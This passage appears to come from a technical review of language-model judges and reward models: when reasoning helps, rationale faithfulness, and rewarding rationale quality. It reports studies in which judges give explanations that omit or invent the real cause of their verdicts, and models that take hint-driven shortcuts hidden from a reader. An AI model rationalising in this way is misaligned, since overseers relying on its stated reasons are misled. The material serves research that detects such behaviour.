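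The newest judges in these on-and-off comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, each gained less than a point on LegalRewardBench from thinking, and newer models have since replaced both. Reasoning can still help strong judges. More effort made o3-mini much more accurate on JudgeBench's reasoning questions. How difficult the pair is for the judge seems to matter more than the judge's size, and reasoning adds little on a benchmark that is easy for a strong judge.

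### Consistency across a set of answers

A judge can also contradict itself, which is a problem when its verdicts have to rank many answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this with SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 19,500 judgements. One measure is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

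Feng and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in only one of the judges they tested on SAGE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It became more consistent as its reasoning setting went from low to high, but they call the improvement minor. They didn't run the same test on weak and strong judges, so we can't confirm from SAGE that weak judges gain more. Results for JudgeLRM, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, hint that larger judges can gain more. On the harder half of SAGE, the 7-billion-parameter version was inconsistent on 64.3% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for its base model. The 3-billion-parameter version was inconsistent on 75.7%, compared with 68.7% for its base model.

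Feng and colleagues got a larger improvement by having judges write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair of answers. This reduced order inconsistency by 16.1% and the number of verdicts needing change by 11.0%. The method also adds little computation, since each rubric is used for 30 judgements. They think judges otherwise shift their criteria to suit the two answers they see.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, but it would rank answers by length rather than quality. Across thirteen models, inconsistency on SAGE correlated strongly with error rates on RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of about 0.89), but a method that reduces one won't necessarily reduce the other.

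### Why a rationale can spoil a score

When a judge rates each answer on a scale, a rationale can hide useful information about the judge's uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this with scores from 1 to 9 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

Just before it writes a score, the judge has a probability *p(k)* for each possible number *k*. The usual method keeps only the most likely number, called the mode. The alternative is to read off the probabilities and take their mean:

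$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\, p(k)$$

Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.5 for a score of 7, 0.4 for 8 and 0.1 for 9. It gives answer B 0.3 for 6, 0.6 for 7 and 0.1 for 8. The most likely score (the mode) is 7 for both, so comparing modes gives a tie. The means are 7.6 and 6.8, so comparing means favours A. When judges scored RewardBench answers without a rationale, the modes tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. On those pairs, comparing the means gave the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama 3.1 8B.

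Writing a rationale first narrows the distribution of scores a judge might give. Once it has written that an answer is "accurate but thin", it may be almost certain to give a 6. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, as a fraction of the whole scale, fell from 0.103 without a rationale to 0.039 with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

The law of total variance shows what a single rationale leaves out. If *s* is the score, *x* the input and *r* the rationale, then over all the rationales a judge could write

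$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, r]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the judge writes a rationale. The second is the variation between rationales, which a single rationale can't show. In the ocean-species example, where the chance of choosing A was 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the rationale, the total variance is 0.236 (counting A as 1 and B as 0), and each term contributes 0.118. A single rationale therefore leaves out half the uncertainty. A direct score doesn't have to equal the average over all rationales, but the measured narrowing is in the direction the formula predicts.

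The experiment included 40 comparisons, across four judges, five test sets and two ways of scoring (one answer at a time, or both in one prompt). With the mean as the score, judging without a rationale did better in 30 of them. When judges scored one answer at a time, removing the rationale raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points with the mean, which uses the judge's full set of probabilities, but by only 1.4 points with the mode.

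The result reversed for small judges that had to name the better answer. These are the RewardBench scores, again taking the mean:

| Judge | Scoring one answer, with a rationale | Scoring one answer, without | Choosing between two, with a rationale | Choosing between two, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
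| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

A small judge seems to need the extra steps to compare two answers at once, and in that case the reasoning helps more than losing the probabilities hurts. Even so, all four judges got their best RewardBench score without a rationale. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, however, GPT-4o chose correctly 87.3% of the time with a rationale and 85.9% without.

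These results are compatible with the gains from thinking in Qwen3, because the judges here are older models that wrote one brief explanation, whereas Qwen3 had learned to reason at length. Part of the advantage of direct scoring may come from the formatting cue in RewardBench's reasoning questions. Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 70.2% to 81.9% without a rationale, which is odd for questions that call for calculation. The safer conclusion is that a short rationale followed by a rounded score is a poor use of tokens.

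### A cost example

If reasoning helps on some pairs and not others, a developer can save money by using it only where it helps. Take an invented judge that is confident about 70% of pairs and unsure about the other 30%. Its direct verdicts are right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second:

$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.81$$

Now let the judge write a rationale for the unsure pairs only, and suppose this lifts its accuracy on them to 75%:

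$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.855$$

Writing rationales for only 30% of pairs raises accuracy from 81% to 85.5%. If each rationale takes 1,000 tokens, this averages 300 tokens per pair, or about 6,700 tokens for each additional correct verdict. Reasoning about every pair would use 1,000 tokens per pair. Total accuracy would stay at 85.5% if accuracy on the confident pairs stayed at 90%, and would fall to 84.1% if overthinking lowered it to 88%.

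The saving depends on identifying the pairs on which the judge is uncertain. Reasoning on a random 30% of pairs would capture only 30% of the gain and reach about 82.4%.

The RewardBench results for Qwen3 4B give a rough idea of what selective thinking could achieve. With thinking on only for hard chat and reasoning questions, average accuracy would be 88.5%, compared with 89.7% with thinking always on and 79.1% with it always off. That keeps about nine tenths of the gain but saves less than a third of the extra computation, because the questions that benefit most also require the most thinking. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the benchmark's category labels and chooses between categories after seeing the results, while a deployed judge has to predict from the pair itself whether thinking will help.

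### Deciding when to reason

**Confidence.** A generative judge already has a measure of its own confidence in the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". A confidence gate compares the margin between them with a threshold *t*, and asks for a rationale only if

$$\big|\log p(A) - \log p(B)\big| < t$$

A judge that gives A a probability of 0.9 has a margin of 2.20, and one that gives it 0.6 has a margin of 0.41. With *t* set at 1, only the second would write a rationale. The reward model CAMEL uses a confidence gate, and a scalar model can do the same with the gap between its two scores. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the longer false answer led by only 0.18, well below the threshold, so a gate would have sent that mistaken judgement on for a rationale.

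A gate that sends only low-confidence pairs for reasoning will miss confident mistakes. If a judge has learned to prefer long answers and gives a longer but worse answer a 0.95 probability of being better, the gate won't send that pair for reasoning. Raising the threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also send many pairs the judge had already got right.

F/S-RM is a single reward model with a fast mode that gives a verdict immediately and a slow mode that reasons first. Any design like this has to train the model for both modes, because if its direct verdicts are poor, its confidence in them will be a poor guide to when to use the slow mode.

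**Disagreement between samples.** A developer can also ask for several direct verdicts and pay for a rationale only when they conflict. Swapping the order of the answers is a simple way to produce a second verdict. The figures from Jayarao and colleagues suggest that such a trigger would fire in roughly the right places:

| RewardBench category, Qwen3 4B | Direct verdict fails to survive a swap | Gain from thinking, in points |
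|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| Hard chat | 27.2% | 18.7 |
| Safety | 11.1% | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 23.6% | 19.0 |

Using thinking only when the direct judge's verdict changes with the order would still miss a good part of the gain. If accuracy is the average over both orders, each pair whose verdict changes counts as half right. Getting all of those pairs right would add at most 11.8 points on reasoning questions, but thinking added 19.0. At least 7 points must therefore have come from pairs that the direct judge got wrong in both orders, which this trigger would not catch. These numbers are approximate because the swap figures come from a sample.

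Either kind of trigger is likely to save fewer rationales when a reward model compares answers from a single policy, as it does in best-of-N sampling and training, because such answers tend to be close in quality. Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on 22% of pairs in SAGE's easier half, where six different models wrote the answers, and on 57% in the harder half, where one model wrote them all. A trigger based on disagreement would therefore fire more than twice as often on the harder half and save less than half the rationales.

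**Routing under a budget.** Instead of setting a threshold by hand, developers can train a separate model, called a router, to predict when reasoning will pay. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed one called RACER, which decides whether Qwen3 should judge a pair with thinking on or off. Without its safeguards against unfamiliar data, the aim is to find the routing policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{correct}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{tokens}] \leq C$$

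where *C* is the budget. The solution puts a price λ on each token. Setting aside a small term that keeps the router's choices partly random, the router should turn thinking on when

$$P(\text{correct with thinking}) - P(\text{correct without}) > \lambda \times \text{extra tokens}$$

Suppose λ is set so that 1,000 tokens of thinking are justified only if they raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Using them is then worthwhile on a pair where they raise the chance of a correct verdict from 0.60 to 0.75, but not on one where they raise it from 0.90 to 0.91. A confidence gate uses only the confidence of the direct verdict. The router also takes into account whether thinking is likely to help, so it can learn to skip a pair that depends on a fact the judge lacks.

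A router trained on one mix of questions may exceed its token budget or choose badly on another. To reduce this risk, RACER trains for a worse mix than the one in its data. It gives more weight to pairs that the judge got wrong and, when checking the budget, to pairs that used many tokens. For accuracy, the weight of pair *i* is proportional to exp((*r̄* − *r_i*)/τ), where *r_i* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *r̄* is the average of these values, and a smaller τ strengthens the effect. A wrong verdict counts *e* ≈ 2.7 times as much as a correct one when τ is 1, and 7.4 times as much when τ is 0.5.

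Zhang and colleagues report that RACER gets better accuracy for its cost than other routers when the test questions differ from the training ones. They also prove that the optimisation problem has a single best policy and that their algorithm approaches it at a steady rate. These proofs apply to training the router and don't guarantee good choices on new pairs. RACER trains for the worst case among reweightings of its training pairs, so this can't prepare it for legal questions, for example, if those pairs contain none.

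### Moving the reasoning into training

Another option is to generate the reasoning only during training. A teacher model reasons about each example, and a student learns to reproduce the teacher's judgement without writing out any reasoning. Z-Reward, which scores images, uses this method.

In principle, such a student can do better than a teacher that writes only one rationale. Suppose the teacher judges each pair many times, and the student *q* learns to predict its verdicts. The student's average loss on input *x* is

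$$-\sum_r p(r \mid x) \sum_z p(z \mid x, r) \log q(z \mid x)$$

where *z* is the verdict. This is lowest when *q(z | x)* equals the sum over rationales, Σ *p(r | x) p(z | x, r)*. In the ocean-species example, the ideal student would give A a probability of 0.62 every time.

If a student keeps its teacher's advantage over a model trained without reasoning, then writing reasons at test time wasn't necessary for that advantage. Two explanations remain from the earlier table of predictions, an inductive bias or knowledge acquired from the teacher. The retained gain alone can't distinguish them, because a larger teacher passes on knowledge through its scores as well as its reasons. A better test would use copies of one model as teacher and student, and compare that student with a second one trained on the same teacher's direct scores. If the student of the reasoning teacher still did better, knowledge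 acquired from the teacher could not explain the difference, and the case for an inductive bias would be much stronger.

The closest evidence for text suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate rationales and then to give verdicts without them, and it kept little of the gain. However, it learned those verdicts from the original labels rather than from a judge that reasons, so this wasn't a full test of distillation. The kind of task may also matter. A student that scores images may be able to assess composition and colour in one pass, whereas a student that judges proofs would have to find a false step without working through the steps before it.

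## Do the written reasons show why the model chose?

If a reward model were just as accurate without rationales, the remaining reason to require them would be to let people see why it chose one answer over another. Rationales can show this only if they reflect what produced the verdict. In experiments, explanations from language-model judges often leave out something that changed the verdict. The clearest results come from models that were prompted to judge and explained their choices afterwards, rather than from reward models trained to reason before choosing.

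### Plausible, correct and faithful

A rationale is **plausible** if a reader finds it convincing, **correct** if its claims about the answers are true, and **faithful** if it describes what led to the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example of two sampled judgements with the same verdict, one of which has an incorrect rationale. Answer A correctly calculates a travel time of about 6.62 hours, while answer B gets a unit conversion wrong and arrives at five minutes. Both judgements chose A. In one rationale, the model pointed out the conversion error. In the other, it called the five-minute figure factually correct and said it preferred A largely for its presentation.

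The rationale that found the error is plausible and correct, but it would be unfaithful if the model chose A for its layout. In that case, the other rationale would be faithful despite being incorrect. It might also seem plausible to a reader who didn't check the conversion.

Anyone can check a rationale's claims against the answers, but the text alone doesn't show whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons for choosing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about reward models that grade reasoning, which receive only the text and can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and checking what else changes.

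### Labels that should make no difference

One test is to attach an irrelevant label to each answer and then swap the labels. If the model's preference switches when the labels do, and its explanation never mentions them, the explanation has left out a cause.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues ran this test on six prompted judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). They used 100 pairs of stories from LitBench and 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with explanatory answers. The labels gave a date (1950 or 2025) or described the author. The shift in the table is the change in how often a judge chose the first answer when the labels swapped places.

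| Judge and label | Test set | Shift, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, date | LitBench | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, author's education | LitBench | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, date | ELI5 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B, author's ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, author's ethnicity | ELI5 | 0 | 25% |

The labels in the first three rows moved many verdicts but rarely appeared in the explanations. Those in the last two rows appeared often but had almost no net effect on verdicts. Across all judges and labels, the labels shifted verdicts more on stories than on factual answers (an average of 23 points against 18) but were mentioned less often (2% against 10%). The explanations were therefore less informative on matters of taste, where a reader has fewer facts to check.

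A judge's explanations can be faithful without mentioning a label every time. If a label changes 30% of verdicts, only the explanations for those verdicts have to mention it. Even by that standard, GPT-4o's mention rate of 0% is too low, and Qwen3's rate of 13% is far too low.

Counting mentions also has limits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which studies general reasoning models, points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it. Real acknowledgements are also hard to detect. When gpt-oss-20b flagged explanations as crediting a hint with influencing the answer, human annotators agreed with only 36% of the flags.

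Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. Their results show that explanations written after a choice are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about rationales written before one. Their earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), in which neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash ever mentioned the labels, has the same limitation.

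### A causal study of rationalisation

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) measured how labels change judges' verdicts and explanations. Five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were usually about equally good. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

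The judges saw the summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 labelled as a language model's work and summary 2 as the work of an older extraction program. With two paraphrases, the second label was in fact false.
- **Flip:** the labels inverted.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the flipped labels first, then the "true" ones.

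A verdict shift is the increase in how often a judge makes the choice that the label favours:

$$\text{shift} = \max\big(0,\; P(\text{favoured choice} \mid \text{labels}) - P(\text{favoured choice} \mid \text{blind})\big)$$

Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed, using only pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. They turned both explanations into vectors and calculated (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The score ranges from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones.

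They also compared three prompts. One asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. Another added four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). The third, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes with quotations, locked those notes, and only then let it score and choose. The table shows how often each judge picked summary 1 without labels and then with the "true" labels:

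| Judge | Brief explanation | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% to 100% | 10% to 68% | 3% to 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% to 86% | 11% to 66% | 4% to 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% to 100% | 21% to 92% | 9% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% to 75% | 17% to 87% | 6% to 7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% to 100% | 14% to 81% | 5% to 5% |

With the brief prompt, labels moved verdicts by 29 to 49 points, and the judges never declared a tie, though the prompt allowed ties. When given criteria, they called 71% to 84% of blind pairs ties, but most of those ties disappeared once labels were present, and the shift grew to between 55 and 71 points. When judges wrote the evidence first, the labels had almost no effect. These judges still called at least 82% of pairs ties, which was correct here, but the result is weak evidence of how they would judge pairs with a real difference.

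It's less clear that the judges followed the labels' content. With flipped labels and the brief prompt, they still chose summary 1 between 75% and 100% of the time. The paper's main text describes this as almost no anchoring on the label, while its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring. Placebo badges also pushed four of the five judges towards summary 1, so the mere presence of labels may explain part of the shift. But judges given the first two prompts changed their verdicts at least 76% of the time when they saw the flipped labels and then the "true" ones, which suggests that the content mattered.

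The explanation results are weaker. Explanations for unchanged verdicts moved by about 0.75 to 0.81 on the 0-to-1 scale. Taken literally, those scores put the two explanations' vectors 120 to 128 degrees apart, which is implausible for texts about the same summaries. Another score measured how far explanations leaned towards the label, with 0.5 meaning no lean. Mistral scored highest of the five models, at only 0.43.

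A test with padded summaries gave more believable figures. Adding redundant text to one summary moved verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 points with the brief prompt, 9 to 14 points with the criteria prompt and at most 2 points with the evidence-first prompt. Between 48% and 70% of the explanations written with criteria matched the cue, for example by praising the padding as detail. Criteria can apparently help a judge make a superficial preference sound reasonable.

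Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and studied only summaries. Their printed prompts for the brief and criteria versions put the verdict before the explanation, so only the evidence-first judge clearly reasoned before choosing. Its stability is consistent with the earlier finding by Jayarao and colleagues that thinking made Qwen3 4B less affected by distractions. Neither result shows that the written reasons give the real cause of the verdict, because a judge's verdict can be unaffected by a label even when its stated reasons are invented.

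### Changing the rationale

A more direct test replaces the rationale and checks whether the verdict changes. *RFEval* (2026) inserts counterfactual reasoning into the output of general reasoning models. It counts a model as faithful if the insertion changes the later reasoning or the answer, and if the reasoning and answer agree both with and without the insertion. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, compares complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and neutral filler. If filler works as well as the complete reasoning, the model needed the format or the extra computation rather than the reasons.

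The Critique-out-Loud experiment by Ankner and colleagues comes close to this test for a reward model that writes text. The model's score depended on the critique, but not necessarily on the reasons a reader would notice in it.

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, ran a cleaner replacement test on LatentGRM, a trained reward model. However, its intermediate steps are vectors instead of words. For each of 398 pairs, they changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a chosen answer, which raised that answer's log-odds by 4.58 on average. They then restored the original rubric and fed in the vectors produced under the edited one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, enough to take an undecided judge from a 50% to a 94% chance of choosing that answer. Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. The intermediate steps therefore carried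 information that helped to decide the verdict.

A reward model's reasoning steps can be useful without being readable. The 8-billion-parameter LatentGRM, which reasons in vectors instead of text, averaged 66.7% on eight test sets with a single vote, while a model trained on the same data to write its evaluations averaged 65.0%. A separate interpreter model can turn the vectors back into text. It recovered the judgement on every criterion in 94% of test cases, but those vectors came from a teacher's written evaluations, so a separate test would be needed to show whether the interpreter's text is faithful to LatentGRM's own judging.

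### Reading the verdict early

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its rationale and see which answer it would give. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence or two, the rest of the rationale probably didn't decide it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this on general reasoning models. In one setting, the prompt included a hint that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. A response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. The model's confidence tended to start high in shortcut responses and grow step by step in honest ones. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 3B, this signal detected shortcuts with an F1 of 0.73 to 0.91 across three settings. GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, scored 0.60 to 0.64, so even a capable reader can evidently miss a shortcut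 that the text hides.

The test is harder to apply to judges. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, a verdict taken from the first token changed 90% of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 48% when the judges could finish writing. The first-token verdict mostly reflected which answer came first. In up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge began with one answer's letter but chose the other after writing out its reasoning, so the text can sometimes overturn an initial choice.

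A classifier that reads the answer from a model's internal activations may detect a word the model is about to write rather than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), such a classifier was at chance sixteen tokens before a reasoning model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, and 86% accurate one token before. Reading the activations at the verdict token doesn't solve this, because *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that after a written rationale this token only copies a choice the judge has already stated.

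*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes information that researchers can decode from a judge, information that can change its verdict, and information the judge used. It demonstrates the first two but not the third. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while classifiers trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed cues such as length. A judge's activations can therefore contain evidence for the right verdict even when the judge gives the wrong one, so finding that evidence in a rationale doesn't prove that it determined the verdict.

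### What an unfaithful rationale is good for

A rationale can be useful even if it gives the wrong reason for the verdict. In the travel-time example, a reader who checks the claim that five minutes is correct will find that the judge made a mistake, whatever led it to choose A.

Yuan and colleagues offer some evidence that feedback can be just as useful when it played no part in the verdict. They gave an untrained Qwen3 8B model 240 answers to revise. Without feedback, 34% of the revised answers met every criterion. With a judge's written evaluation, 57% did, and text that the interpreter had reconstructed from vectors worked about as well (58%). The interpreter's text played no part in any verdict. Some of the gain must come from the feedback telling the model the criteria, since it never saw the rubric.

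The reader in that experiment was a language model, and none of the experiments above measured whether people catch more of a judge's mistakes when they can read its reasons. A test of this would compare how often people accept wrong verdicts with and without the rationale, since fluent reasons could either expose an error or make it more convincing. Rejecting every verdict with a bad reason would also discard many correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found right verdicts with flawed critiques in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, judging critiques by their similarity to human ones.

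### Why accuracy and faithfulness come apart

Suppose a model's rationales favour the right answer on 70% of pairs, while its immediate preference is right on 80%. If the verdict always follows the rationale, accuracy is 70%. Following the immediate preference instead raises accuracy to 80%, but then the rationale doesn't explain the verdict. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in LatentRM, whose final scores often ranked answers correctly when its written scores didn't.

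A faithful rationale can also give a bad reason. In the ocean-species example, the prompted judge repeatedly praised answer B for its detail and chose it, although the user had asked for only two names. Its explanation may have been faithful, and a developer could have learned from it that the judge overvalued detail.

Outcome-only training rewards a correct verdict whether or not it depends on the rationale. *Why2Speak* adds a 30% bonus to the reward for a correct decision if the model would have decided differently from a truncated version of its reasoning. This encourages the model to depend on its text, but it could also teach the model to start with the wrong decision and then correct itself, which would earn the bonus without making the stated reasons more truthful.

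## Does rewarding the content of the rationale improve the verdicts?

Several methods from 2026 reward a model for good reasons as well as for a correct verdict, and they usually make verdicts two to four points more accurate than rewarding the verdict alone. The gains are clearest on tests of correctness and less consistent on human choices. Both models in each comparison write a rationale, so these experiments measure the effect of supervising the reasons and can't show whether writing them helps.

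### Right by luck

A judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time. Suppose a model finds the real difference between the answers in 50 of 100 attempts, always chooses correctly when it does, and guesses in the other 50. It gives 75 correct verdicts, 25 of them by luck, so if every correct verdict earns a reward, a third of the rewarded rationales are bad. If a guess had only a one in a hundred chance of being right, as on many mathematics problems, luck would explain about 1% of the rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that developers who train models on mathematics often drop true-or-false and multiple-choice problems for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Preference pairs can't be rewritten this way, because the task is to choose between two answers.

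In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the fault with a user who froze during a presentation. Answer A expresses sympathy and offers some advice in a bulleted list. Answer B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly chooses A, but its only stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan. Outcome-only training gives this rationale the same reward as one that cited A's sympathy.

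Pure guessing does limited harm. In the example with 100 attempts, a sound rationale earns an average reward of 1 and a guess earns 0.5, so training still favours sound rationales. Shortcuts are more dangerous because they match the labels more often than guessing does. If careful checking matches noisy human labels 80% of the time and preferring the better-formatted answer matches them 75% of the time, checking raises the average reward by only 0.05.

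### Counting the human reasons that a model finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how closely a model's reasons match those of human annotators. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, 250 each from code, general, multilingual and STEM questions. GPT-5 split the annotators' written reasons into lists of separate points, with an average of 4.4 points per comparison. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and found that they reflected the original reasons.

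Each judge then lists its five most important reasons before its verdict. Another language model matches these reasons with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. The judge's **rationale consistency** is the average of *S*/*n* over all comparisons, where *S* is the highest total score that any such matching achieves and *n* is the number of human points.

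One of the comparisons is a request for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing in advance. The annotators preferred answer B and made four points:

- Answer A never names the game.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Answer A breaks the length limit.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 counted the characters and identified the missing name and the missing idea, matching three of the four points. o3-mini credited B for its emojis, its labelled options and its heading, which claims that the advertisements are under 100 characters. It matched none of the points.

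Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% below o3's, although the two were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro at similar accuracy. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points made by human annotators. The researchers call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model hiding its aims during training. Their measure can detect a mismatch in reasons but not an intent to deceive. It also counts a valid reason as a miss if the annotators didn't mention it.

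### Adding the measure to the reward

The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on HelpSteer3. The baseline used the ordinary outcome-only reward. The other version multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons, called average precision:

$$R = \text{correct} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_k m_k\, P(k)$$

Here *correct* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the reward for a wrong verdict is 0 however good the reasons are. As before, *n* is the number of human points. *m_k* is 1 if the model's *k*-th reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, and *P(k)* is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the annotators made four points, the verdict is correct, and the model's first, second and fifth reasons match. The reward is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/4 = 0.65. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 ≈ 0.36. The model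 therefore gets a higher reward for putting important reasons first.

| Base model and test | Outcome-only | With the rationale reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% | 6.3 |

The paper reports that both models gained more than 7 points on JudgeBench, but its scores show a gain of 6.3 for the larger model. With 350 pairs, each JudgeBench score has a standard error of a little over two points, so the smaller model's 9.1-point gain is hard to attribute to chance, while the 6.3-point gain is less certain. The gains also vary by subject. The smaller model improved by 12.5 points on mathematics. The larger one didn't improve there but gained 19 points on coding, or eight of 42 pairs.

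Extra computation at test time can't explain these gains, since both versions write out their reasons. The second version also learned from the annotators' reasons, which contained information missing from the labels, such as particular bugs, false claims and failures to follow instructions. Judges score higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench when they find such errors. The rationale reward made the models better at finding errors on these new tests, but during training the two versions matched the human labels almost equally often.

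Outcome-only training also made the reasons worse. The base model recovered 25.1% of the human points, compared with 21.1% after outcome-only training and 37.2% with the rationale reward. On a separate set of creative writing, the figures were 23.9%, 16.8% and 25.3%. Outcome-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline in five of their six tests, where outcome-only training raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed rationales.

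When only the rationale was rewarded, the model learned to give reasons that matched the points humans had made, but its verdicts contradicted those reasons because its reward didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers conclude that training needs to reward both the rationale and the verdict.

### Other ways to reward reasons

Human critiques are expensive to collect, and most preference data has none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* addresses this with a method called RM-NLHF. For pairs with a human critique, the judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, even a lucky one, plus a bonus if its main arguments are similar enough to the human ones. For other pairs, a second reward model predicts the bonus. The researchers train it on the human critiques and keep updating it because the judge's writing changes during training.

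Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. A verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's rationale. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the score for the rationale is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A rationale that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9 ≈ 0.67. Leaving out the mistaken point would raise the score to 6/8 = 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, only correct verdicts get the bonus.

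The points also help when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from a pair because every attempt reaches the same verdict. If all the attempts are correct, the bonus separates the better rationales from the worse. If all are wrong, the system shows the judge which points one attempt missed and lets it try again, without revealing the preferred answer. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces the failed one.

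Lai and colleagues reward a rationale only if the verdict is correct and a judging model finds that the rationale identifies the decisive reasons in a reference. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3 it summarised the human reviews, and for the other data it explained a label it had already seen.

*Judging the Justification* rejects references altogether, on the grounds that a rationale can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble one while making false claims. Its method treats a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to establish the verdict, and scores it on three qualities:

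- **Soundness:** the answers support the rationale's claims, and its conclusions follow from them.
- **Coverage:** the rationale deals with the important differences. A language model lists these without seeing the rationale or its verdict.
- **Decision support:** the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

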